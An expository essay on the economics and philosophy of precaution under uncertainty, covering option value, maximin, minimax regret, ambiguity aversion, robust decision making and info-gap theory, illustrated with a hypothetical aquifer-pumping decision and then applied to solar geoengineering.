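| Both smaller | −10.81 |

A society that could avert only one of the three catastrophes should choose the largest. If it began there, each further precaution would make it better off, and it would end up averting all three. But it would do better to avert only the two smaller ones. To discover this, it has to compare whole combinations of precautions.

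These results depend on precautions being expensive relative to the whole economy. In the first example, society should avert both catastrophes if averting each one costs less than a third of consumption, exactly one if it costs between a third and 40%, and neither if it costs more. For a cheap precaution such as a local flood barrier, the ordinary test works well, although many small projects can add up to a large one. Martin and Pindyck also assume that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, since otherwise a second threat would not make averting the first more valuable.

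Precautionary arguments usually concern one threat at a time, but an argument that succeeds for climate change might also succeed for pandemics, nuclear terrorism and several other threats. If each argument justified giving up 30% of consumption, society could not act on all of them, because just four such sacrifices would add up to more than everything it consumes. Anyone defending a very costly precaution therefore has to say which other precautions people could still afford.

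Studies of climate thresholds face the same difficulty. Lemoine and Traeger's planner considers only one tipping point, and they expect that several would influence policy more strongly. Martin and Pindyck's results suggest that adding separate estimates for each tipping point would give the wrong total, especially where one policy reduces several dangers. Cutting emissions, for example, lowers the chance of crossing every threshold that depends on temperature. In the district, a desalination plant could supply the farms during a drought or if the wells turned salty. The board might reject the plant if it considered either danger alone, but find it worth building if it considered both.

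## Option value when both acting and waiting are irreversible

If the board holds the water table at 40 metres this year, it can still allow pumping to 45 metres next year. But if it allows pumping to 45 metres now and the aquifer turns salty, it cannot make the water fresh again. If the board will know more next year, being able to choose then is worth something now, even to people who don't mind risk. Economists call this option value. The board's comparisons so far have mostly left it out, because they treated the decision as a single choice made with today's knowledge.

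### The price of closing a choice

Two papers established the idea in 1974. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a piece of land when the benefits of each are uncertain. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often.

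Someone who preserves the forest can choose again after learning more about its value, while someone who has cut it down cannot. The road therefore has to be better than keeping the forest for now and making the best choice later, not just better than keeping the forest forever.

Suppose a project earns 10 million euros in each of two periods and has a 30% chance of causing a single irreversible loss of 60 million, whether it runs for one period or two. Starting now has an expected value of 20 − 18 = 2 million euros, so the project would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

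Now suppose that by the second period everyone will know whether the project is harmful. If it is harmless, which has a 70% probability, the owners start it then and earn 10 million. If it is harmful, they never start it. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 million, so they should wait, even though they give up the first period's earnings.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general rule for irreversible investments, which is to commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here deferring costs 10 million. The information would let the owners avoid a harmful project, which would earn 10 million in the second period but lose 60 million. There is a 30% chance that the project is harmful, so avoiding the net loss of 50 million has an expected value of 15 million. Waiting is therefore worth 5 million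 more than committing now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, traces the result to a mathematical inequality. If V is the value of starting in the second period and E means the expected value, then

E[max(V, 0)] ≥ max(E[V], 0).

The left side is the owners' expected payoff if they learn V before they choose, and the right side is what they expect if they choose first. V is 10 million if the project is harmless and −50 million if it is harmful, so its expected value is −8 million. The left side is 7 million and the right side is 0. Fisher defines option value as the difference between the two, which is the value that the information adds to waiting.

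Financial economists use "option value" for the value of being able to postpone an investment. Fisher argues that the two concepts are equivalent, but in this example being able to postpone is worth only 5 million, because the owners could otherwise have started at once and gained 2 million. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites later work by Christian Traeger showing that the concepts are related but distinct. The chapter also warns against adding option value to a project's other costs and benefits, because a proper comparison of starting now with waiting already includes it.

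### Changing one assumption at a time

The case for waiting depends on several features of the example. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time, with values in millions of euros.

| Change to the example | Starting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 | Wait |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 2 | 0 | Start |
| The chance to start lapses with probability 0.8 | 2 | 1.4 | Start |
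| The damage can be repaired for 5 | 18.5 | 8.5 | Start |
| Waiting has a 20% chance of causing a separate loss of 30 | 2 | 1 | Start |

If the owners learn nothing by waiting, a project that starts in the second period earns 10 million against an expected loss of 18 million. Nobody would start it then, so waiting is worth nothing and they should start now. But waiting can be the better choice even if they aren't certain to learn the truth. With a chance r of learning it in time, waiting is worth 7r million, which is more than the 2 million from starting now whenever r is above 29%.

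If the opportunity may lapse, waiting can be irreversible too. A licence may expire, or the people who know how to build the project may find other work. Some opponents of a pause in AI development similarly warn that it could become permanent. In the example, an 80% chance of a lapse reduces the value of waiting to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 million. The owners should start now if the chance of a lapse is more than 71%.

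When the damage is cheap to repair, the owners can start the project and pay for repairs if necessary. In the last row, the project would have prevented a separate danger, such as drought ruining farms. The expected loss of 6 million from that danger reduces the value of waiting to only 1 million.

Option value can support either side in a dispute over precaution. It favours the choice that keeps more valuable possibilities open, provided that useful information will arrive while they remain open. In an ordinary year, that means refusing to let farmers pump groundwater from deeper down. In a drought, the farmers can reply that a bankrupt farm may never reopen. Even if new farmers took over the land, the families who lost it might never get it back.

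There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. This uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Option value looked much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The cost of committing now, without another year to learn, was more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

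### When only crossing reveals the threshold

Holding the water table at 40 metres for a year doesn't tell the farmers whether there is a threshold between 40 and 45. At most, if salt is slow to arrive, it gives them some reassurance about earlier pumping. Waiting on its own therefore has little or no option value. If nobody is investigating the threshold, the board should compare the gain with the expected loss, and should not stop merely in the hope that the answer will turn up.

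Going deeper gives the farmers information, but unlike the owners in the two-period example, they would get the bad news too late to avoid the harm.

Research can help locate the threshold without crossing it. Suppose pumping five more metres would bring in 3 million euros. Under the uniform prior, the board should stop, because a 1/12 chance of losing 50 million euros is an expected loss of about 4.2 million. A perfect survey would let the board pump in the 11 cases out of 12 in which the next five metres are safe. The survey would therefore be worth 11/12 × 3 = 2.75 million euros, and the board should pay for it if it costs less than that.

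Real surveys are imperfect. Suppose test drilling has an 80% chance of detecting a threshold if one lies in those five metres, and never raises a false alarm. After a clear result, the hazard is 1.8% and the expected loss is 0.9 million euros, so the farmers can pump. The drilling is worth about 2 million euros, allowing for the thresholds it would miss. If the drilling had a 1% chance of letting in the salt, it would still be worth about 1.4 million.

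A survey is worthless if no result could change the decision. For example, if even the most reassuring result would only reduce the hazard from 8.3% to 7%, the expected loss would still be 3.5 million euros and the farmers should stop anyway. The same test is useful for proposals to wait for more science. Measurements of the Atlantic circulation may fail it if they only lengthen a record that cannot show whether there is a threshold. Studies of how the circulation works, or of collapses in the distant past, might be more likely to change the decision.

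### Emissions persist, and so does capital

In the district, waiting means staying at a depth that the wells have already reached. In climate policy, "waiting" often means postponing emission cuts, so the world keeps moving towards any threshold. But cutting emissions also commits resources that nobody can recover. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the resulting conflict. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage is irreversible, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

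In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls the irreversible costs of acting sunk costs, and the irreversible damage that acting avoids sunk benefits. If the government makes a power company fit filters to its chimneys and the pollution proves harmless, the company cannot get its money back, so an analysis that ignores sunk costs is too favourable to acting now. But acting now also avoids pollution that would last for decades, and ignoring that benefit makes an analysis too favourable to delay. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning lowered the optimal level of emissions today if pollution control involved no sunk costs, but could raise or lower it if some of the costs were sunk.

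Pindyck's own model asks when a society should pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to end its emissions. The harm done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. If θ₀ is the level of harm that would justify acting in a world without uncertainty, the society should wait until the harm reaches

θ* = θ₀ × γ/(γ − 1),

where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes less predictable. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward or downward trend and annual volatility of 20%, γ is 2. The society should then wait until the harm is twice as great as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require.

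In another version, the amount of pollution fluctuates instead, and the harm grows with the square of that amount. Ending emissions of 0.3 million tons a year costs 4 billion dollars. The table shows how many million tons of pollution there must be before the society should act.

| Size of random yearly fluctuations | No pollution decays | 2% decays each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.48 | 11.08 |
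| 1.0 | 6.74 | 13.05 |
| 4.0 | 16.21 | 25.75 |

Both irreversibilities matter in Pindyck's model. Pollution that never decays justifies acting much earlier, but greater uncertainty always justifies waiting longer. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to the cost of a permanent reduction in emissions, whereas a short delay adds only a short period of emissions.

That explanation is much weaker near a threshold, because a short delay could cause the whole catastrophe. Pindyck concedes that assuming every cost of the policy is unrecoverable may be extreme. Delay can also have sunk costs, because companies may build coal plants in the meantime. *To build or not to build?* finds that a rising carbon tax discourages investment in such polluting assets, which reduces emissions in the short term.

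Other models produce different results. Saphores and Carr find no simple effect when environmental uncertainty is small, but conclude that society should cut emissions immediately when it is large enough. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, note that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage, and revisit this result for a tipping point whose crossing is uncertain. Using the example of an invasive species, they suggest that policy disputes may persist because people define precaution differently and disagree about how irreversible the damage is.

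### When the prospect of learning calls for caution

The two-period project was all or nothing, but a government can usually choose how much to emit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some earlier conclusions need changing when development can be partial. The prospect of better information may then justify developing either less or more today.

In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general condition for how the prospect of better information affects the best level of use today. One more unit of use today changes the best result people can expect later, by an amount that depends on their beliefs at that later time. Better information reduces today's best level of use if this amount is a concave function of those beliefs, and increases it if the function is convex.

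Suppose an extra unit of pumping today later costs the district nothing if the farmers come to believe that the rock is sound, 10 euros if they come to believe that it is poor, and 2 euros if they remain evenly divided, as they will without research. With research they end up certain one way or the other, and the expected cost rises from 2 euros to 5, so they should pump less today. But if the cost when they are divided is 8 euros, research lowers the expected cost to 5, and they should pump more.

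Epstein's condition is hard to apply because the later effects depend on what people would choose after learning. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) works out what the condition requires for a pollutant that accumulates. In their model, people enjoy using a product that may be toxic, and some of what they use in the first period remains in the environment. Scientists learn more about its toxicity before people decide how much to use in the second.

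Better information then lets people avoid serious mistakes later, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back today. But it also makes their future exposure less predictable, because they will use a lot after good news and little after bad. Cautious people prepare for that uncertainty by using less now.

Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let v(c) be the value of consuming an amount c in the second period. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, where each dash means taking a derivative. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people save to prepare for an uncertain future. Gollier and colleagues show that better information reduces use today only if

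P ≥ 2A.

This condition is also sufficient when the risk is small, when there are only two possible levels of toxicity, or when v belongs to a certain family of standard functions. For functions outside that family, there is always a case where better information calls for more use today and another where it calls for less.

In the simplest standard utility function, as in Weitzman's model, an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η). Then A is η/c and P is (η + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if η is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of η ranging from 0.1 to 100. When η is exactly 1, learning makes no difference unless something limits later choices. They suggest that this may explain why learning has little effect in several climate models that set η to 1.

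In one numerical example, scientists initially consider two levels of toxicity equally likely, and research can shift the odds to 70:30 either way. When η is 0.5, the prospect of this research cuts the best level of use today from 10 units to 4, or to below 2 if people cannot remove the pollutant later. When η is 2, the same prospect raises the best level of use today if people can remove the pollutant later. If they cannot, slightly better information sometimes raises that level and sometimes lowers it.

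Irreversibility is a separate reason for restraint only if people might later want to undo more than they can. Gollier and colleagues thought this unlikely for the climate, since people would have to want to remove more greenhouse gas than they emitted. Such a wish is easier to imagine if there is a threshold. If much of Greenland's ice were lost, for example, people might want concentrations below the pre-industrial level so that the ice could regrow.

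*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept changes in consumption over time. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to preserve more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a "weak economic basis". The prospect of research is therefore a clear reason to delay an all-or-nothing commitment if the answer will come in time, but a much less reliable reason to reduce an activity by degrees.

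### Irreversibility in law

Sunstein criticizes the strong precautionary principle but defends a narrower one based on option value. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The amount should depend on what the option is worth, so the principle does not require preventing the harm at any price.

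Sunstein recognises that every loss is irreversible in the sense that it can't be undone, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. The law therefore has to ask whether a loss is serious as well as permanent. He also accepts that money spent on regulation may be impossible to recover, so irreversibility can count against a precaution as well as for it.

One of his applications is to environmental injunctions, which let a court halt a project while officials study its effects. This resembles the two-period example because the court gives up some of the project's early benefits so that officials can still act on what they learn. Halting the project makes most sense if the study could change the decision and the delay would not destroy a worthwhile project. For example, if the district had applied to build a sea barrier before the winter storms, an injunction until spring might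 itself let in the salt.

Sunstein treats catastrophe separately from irreversibility because a harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should give special attention to the worst outcomes, partly because people may underestimate the expected loss and politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The principle also applies when regulators cannot assign probabilities to those outcomes and so cannot calculate expected loss or option value in the usual way.

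## Decision rules that do without agreed probabilities

Expected loss and option value both depend on probabilities, and the district's four priors give four different hazards for the same step. Some decision rules use no probabilities, and others use several sets at once. These rules could let the board avoid arguing about priors, but it would still have to decide which outcomes to consider, and that decision can lead to the same argument.

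### Maximin

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only requires people to rank the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows its main weakness with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This would be absurd if the scenario with outcomes of 7 and 15 had a probability of 99%.

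The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He borrows most of his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. Gardiner would apply it only when:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes
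- the threats are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, because the premium is small and losing an uninsured house could ruin the owner. Gardiner argues that climate change fits them too, since the world could afford to stabilise emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim that the principle matches people's intuitions about such cases. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

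In an ordinary year, the board could use Gardiner's principle to refuse the farmers' request if the extra crops didn't matter much. In the drought, the guaranteed minimum is itself a catastrophe, because holding the water table at 40 metres may ruin the farms. Gardiner's principle then gives no answer, but plain maximin does. Salt would cost 50 million euros and the ruin of the farms 30 million, so under maximin the board should hold the water table at 40 metres, even if the farms are almost certain to fail and the salt is very unlikely to enter.

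### Break-even analysis and four objections

Sunstein has also examined maximin under what he calls Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. He points out that regulators can sometimes avoid the problem of unknown probabilities with break-even analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting wherever in that range the benefits fall.

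The board can do the same with hazards. When five more metres were worth only 1 million euros, it could refuse without choosing a prior, because pumping would break even at a hazard of 2% and all four priors imply a hazard above that.

In the drought, the board has to compare two unknown probabilities. Salt would cost five-thirds as much as the farms' ruin, so pumping is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of ruin by more than five-thirds of the hazard from salt. Under the four priors, that hazard ranges from 3.1% to 8.3%. The board should therefore allow pumping if it would cut the chance of ruin by more than 13.9 percentage points, and refuse if it would cut it by less than 5.2. Between those figures, break-even analysis doesn't settle whether to pump.

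Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin in such cases. One is that the rule is trivial, because nobody needs a theory to justify spending a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe. This objection is fair for cases that easily meet Gardiner's conditions, but it doesn't apply to the drought, where avoiding one catastrophe may cause the other.

Economists also object that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known probabilities, but he accepts that it can succeed when people know a range of probabilities. It succeeds in the drought example. If the board knew that the hazard from salt was below 9% and that the farms had at least a 50% chance of ruin without the water, maximin would still require it to refuse.

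Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they gave every event a probability. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two dogs, but that this wouldn't make the probabilities well founded. Similarly, an observer might infer from the board's decision what odds it gave to salt and ruin, but the board can't use those odds to make the decision in the first place.

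Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to maximin is that regulators rarely know so little about the probabilities. They can often say that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. When both options may be catastrophic, even rough ranges can be enough to choose between them if the ranges are far apart, but maximin does not use them.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. If the worst cases are about equally bad and one option has a far better best case, he suggests that regulators might choose that option. This could favour pumping if salt and bankruptcy would do similar damage, because only pumping can produce the larger harvest.

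### The dying lake

Minimax regret accounts for missed opportunities as well as bad outcomes. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any option could have achieved in that scenario. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest. This requires numerical values for the results, because a ranking does not show how large the gaps are.

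The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compares the two rules using the example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. People could treat it with iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the lake would survive only if treated, recover even without treatment, or die even with it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The table shows the value of each outcome, with the regret in brackets.

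| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 (0) | −5 (5) | −17 (5) | −17 | 5 |
| Leave it alone | −12 (7) | 0 (0) | −12 (0) | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because treating a doomed lake would harm the animals as well. Minimax regret favors treating it, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved would lose the most compared with the best choice. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, so he regards leaving the lake alone as the cautious choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

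Neither rule uses the probability that the treatment will work. On these values, treating the lake has the higher expected value only if that probability is above 5/12, or about 42%. Minimax regret favors treating the lake even if the probability is 1%, and maximin favors leaving it untreated even if the probability is 99%.

The rules can also disagree about the aquifer. Suppose the drought is so severe that the farms will certainly fail without more water. Holding the water table at 40 metres then loses 30 million euros, while pumping loses 50 million if there is a threshold in the next five metres and nothing if there isn't. Maximin favours holding, which has the smaller worst-case loss. Minimax regret favours pumping, because pumping has a regret of 20 million if there is a threshold, while holding has a regret of 30 million if there is none.

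Now suppose someone points out that the farms might survive without the extra water. If they did, and pumping let in the salt, the regret would be 50 million euros, so minimax regret would switch to holding. The switch depends only on whether the board includes this scenario, not on how likely it is. If the board leaves it out as too improbable, it has judged a probability before applying a rule that supposedly needs none.

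### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose which colour to bet on. This dislike of poorly known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. It seems to support precaution, because the probabilities of crossing a threshold whose location is unknown are very poorly known.

Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, identify two ways in which ambiguity aversion affects policy. It changes how much a planner will pay to make a crossing less likely, and how much weight she gives to her choices' effects before and after a crossing. In their earlier climate paper, Lemoine and Traeger show that either influence can strengthen or weaken precaution. They replace the average of the two possible futures with

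f⁻¹[(1 − h) f(V₀) + h f(V₁)],

where h is the hazard, V₀ and V₁ are the values of the future without and with a crossing, and f is a curve that flattens as value rises. The flattening reduces the weight of good results relative to bad ones. If f is a straight line, the formula gives the ordinary average.

Suppose V₀ is 100, V₁ is 25 and f is the square root. A planner who doesn't mind ambiguity always values cutting the hazard by one percentage point at 0.75. A planner who dislikes ambiguity values a cut from 1% to zero at almost 1.00, but a cut from 91% to 90% at only about 0.55. When a crossing is very likely, she would rather keep her resources for the bad future than use them to slightly improve her chance of escaping it. The yearly hazard in the climate model is small, which is why ambiguity aversion raised the carbon tax slightly.

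The effects of the precaution may also be poorly known. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a model by Peixin Liu and colleagues in which aversion to ambiguity about climate damage raises the optimal emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cuts lowers them. In the district, ambiguity aversion would count against pumping if records of past droughts gave a good estimate of the farms' chance of ruin. If the drought was unlike any on record, ambiguity aversion could also count against holding.

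*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution is better founded on risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. One advantage is that the case for caution remains when scientists pin down the hazard. In the drought, risk avoidance gives extra weight to salt, the larger loss, but also some to the ruin of the farms.

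### Robust decision making

A different approach is to look for an option that does reasonably well whatever the truth turns out to be. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. The method has four main steps:

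1. The people involved list their aims, their options and what they don't know, and analysts build a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run the model many times to see how each option performs in a wide range of plausible futures.
3. They look for what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. They use these weaknesses to improve the options or invent new ones, and repeat the tests.

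*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how Robalino and Lempert used the method to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. They selected 1,611 combinations of plausible values for the unknown quantities in their model and measured each policy's regret across them. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which probabilities would favour each policy, so decision-makers could see what they had to believe to prefer it.

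In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) also applied the method to a town that pollutes a lake, which may suddenly fill with algae once pollution passes an unknown threshold. They compared maximising expected utility and a precautionary principle with three robust approaches: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing well enough in many futures, and keeping options open. The three robust approaches favoured similar strategies. They found that these may be preferable to the strategy with the highest expected utility when the uncertainty is deep and there are enough alternatives to choose from. In another lake model, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* found that the strategy with the highest expected utility performed much worse when tested under deep uncertainty.

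### Counting futures in the aquifer

Suppose the board wants to keep the salt out and the farms in business, but knows neither threshold. The farms may survive with the water table at 40 metres, or may need it lowered to 41, 42, 43, 44 or 45. The salt threshold may lie in any of the next 60 metres. The six possible needs and 60 possible salt thresholds make 360 possible futures. The board counts a depth as successful in a future if the farms get enough water and no salt enters.

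An analyst might object that most of these futures are duplicates. Nobody proposes to pump below 45 metres, so it makes no difference whether the salt threshold is at 50 metres or 90. She would therefore list only six possibilities for the salt threshold, one for each of the next five metres and one for anything deeper, which gives 36 futures.

| Depth of water table | Successful in the list of 360 futures | Successful in the list of 36 futures |
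|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 17% | 17% |
| 41 metres | 33% | 28% |
| 42 metres | 48% | 33% |
| 43 metres | 63% | 33% |
| 44 metres | 78% | 28% |
| 45 metres | 92% | 17% |

The long list favours 45 metres, and the short list favours 42 or 43. Both lists cover the same possibilities and differ only in whether a salt threshold below 45 metres counts as 55 possibilities or one. Counting futures gives each of them equal weight, so the long list acts like a uniform prior, and the short list acts like a prior that puts the salt much closer. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry about robustness in general. Exactly one of the futures will happen, so they find it hard to deny that a measure of how many futures favour an option is really a probability.

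The result also depends on what the board considers good enough. If it could tolerate losses up to 30 million euros, holding the water table at 40 metres would succeed in every future, because the ruin of the farms would no longer count as a failure.

The board can avoid counting if it finds an option that succeeds in every future. Suppose it could spend 4 million euros to hire a mobile desalination plant that would supply enough water to save the farms during the drought. The water table could then stay at 40 metres. If the board can accept that cost, it doesn't need to know where either threshold lies. Robust decision making is most useful when it leads people to look for such options, and less useful for choosing between two options that each fail in some futures.

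### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a decision stops giving an acceptable result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it, and according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* it grew out of work on mechanical reliability. The user chooses a minimum acceptable result and then considers larger and larger errors in the estimate. The robustness of a decision q is

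α̂(q) = the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, û).

Here û is the best estimate, u is a possible true value, R is the result, and r is the minimum acceptable result. U(α, û) is the set of values within an error of size α of û. It contains only û when α is zero and grows with α. The user chooses the decision with the largest robustness.

Suppose hydrologists estimate that salt will enter at 60 metres and agronomists estimate that the farms need the water table at 42. If both estimates could be wrong by the same number of metres, the most robust depth is 51 metres, halfway between them. Salt stays out and the farms survive as long as each estimate is off by less than 9 metres.

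If the board thought the hydrologists could easily be wrong by three times as much as the agronomists, the most robust depth would be 46.5 metres, leaving margins of 13.5 metres for the salt and 4.5 for the farms. Info-gap theory doesn't require a probability for either error, but the user has to decide how a possible error in one estimate compares with a possible error in the other. The board probably couldn't do this without some idea of which errors are more likely.

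The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap decision theory for years. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that the theory's measure of robustness is a simple case of maximin, because it judges each decision by the worst result within a region. He also identifies it with an older measure called the radius of stability, which *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) defines as the radius of the largest circle around the estimate within which a decision remains acceptable.

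Ben-Haim (2012), an essay on risk analysis, compares info-gap robustness with worst-case robustness, which Ben-Haim treats as distinct. In practice, ordinary maximin requires the board to say how bad things could get, whereas info-gap theory can lead it to ask how bad they could get before a plan fails. This difference doesn't answer Sniedovich's more damaging objection, which is that the info-gap measure is local. It tests a decision only near the estimate, so it is badly suited to cases where the estimate could be far from the truth.

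The aquifer is such a case. When the board calculated its recommendation of 51 metres, it never considered a salt threshold at 43 metres, because that is 17 metres from the estimate. It would have recommended 51 metres whether a threshold at 43 was nearly impossible or quite likely. Info-gap theory is more useful when people have a reasonably good estimate and want to know how much error a plan can withstand.

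### Robust satisficing

To satisfice is to settle for a good enough result instead of seeking the best. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives a good enough result under the widest set of circumstances. The circumstances can be possible futures, as in the aquifer table, or sets of probabilities, such as the board's four priors.

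Mogensen and Thorstad ask why people should choose an option that is good enough under many priors instead of one that is best under many. They answer by comparing priors to voters. Under the domain criterion, each prior counts as a vote for the option with the highest expected value under that prior, as in an ordinary election. Under robust satisficing, each prior counts as a vote for every option that is acceptable under it, as in approval voting.

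In ordinary elections, similar candidates can split the vote and lose to one that most voters like less. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mixture, each may get 30%, and the tax wins with 40%. With approval voting, most supporters of one mixture would probably approve of the other too. Vote splitting matters for policy because analysts can divide any option into as many versions as they like.

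The defence works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. Researchers who use robust decision making often define "good enough" as low regret, but then adding an option can change whether the others are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but in that case nobody's choice would have caused any regret.

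Suppose five more metres would bring in 3 million euros in an ordinary year. Pumping has the higher expected value under two of the board's four priors and stopping under the other two, so the domain criterion gives a tie. If an option is acceptable when it has no expected loss, stopping is acceptable under all four priors and pumping under only two, so robust satisficing selects stopping. But if the board requires an expected gain of at least 200,000 euros, stopping is acceptable under none of the priors and pumping is still acceptable under two, so the same rule selects pumping.

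The board also has to decide which priors to include. A hydrologist could break the tie under the domain criterion by adding another uniform prior that runs down to 110 metres, because that prior also favours stopping. If the board tried to prevent this by giving each prior a probability of being correct, it could average their hazards and would no longer need a special rule. With equal weights, the average hazard is 5.9% and the expected loss is about 2.9 million euros, so the board should pump.

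Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights need not be probabilities. The evidence might support the whole set of priors without making any one of them correct, in which case it makes no sense to ask how likely each is to be correct. They are unsure whether this will persuade people, partly because researchers in the field often speak of probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that one prior is correct. Even if the reply succeeds, the board still has to choose the weights, and the hydrologist's extra prior shows that this choice can determine whether the farmers get their water.

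## Two disputes in which both sides appeal to catastrophe

The water board's dilemma also arises on a much larger scale. In the disputes over solar geoengineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), people on each side argue that the other side's policy could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Both sides have some evidence, so a rule that requires only evidence can't settle these disputes. Expected loss, option value and break-even analysis can at least show where the two sides disagree.

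### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form a thin haze of droplets. Researchers know such a haze cools the planet because volcanoes produce it too. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or two. The droplets soon fall out of the air, so the flights would have to continue as long as people wanted the cooling.

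The best argument for geoengineering is that climate thresholds may be close. Warming is already within the estimated threshold ranges for coral reefs, Greenland and West Antarctica, and ending all emissions would do little more than stop further warming. Geoengineering could lower the temperature within a few years. *Climate tipping points and solar geoengineering* (Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh, 2016) compared banning geoengineering, using it to prevent tipping and using it only after tipping. The policy with the lowest expected loss combined it with emission cuts from the start. Futerman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the physical evidence and found that geoengineering would mostly reduce the danger where temperature drives the tipping. But they found few direct studies, and for some systems the effect is unclear.

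Opponents reply that nobody knows what the haze would do to rainfall and harvests in particular regions. *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (Biermann et al., 2022) adds that the prospect of a cheap remedy could weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that no existing institution could govern the technology fairly. It calls on governments to rule out deployment, outdoor experiments and public funding.

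A sudden stop is another danger, because the haze would hide warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. Jones and colleagues (2013) used 11 climate models to simulate 50 years of geoengineering that offset rising carbon dioxide and then ended abruptly. Temperatures rose rapidly in every model. Plants, animals and farmers would have much less time to adapt than under ordinary warming.

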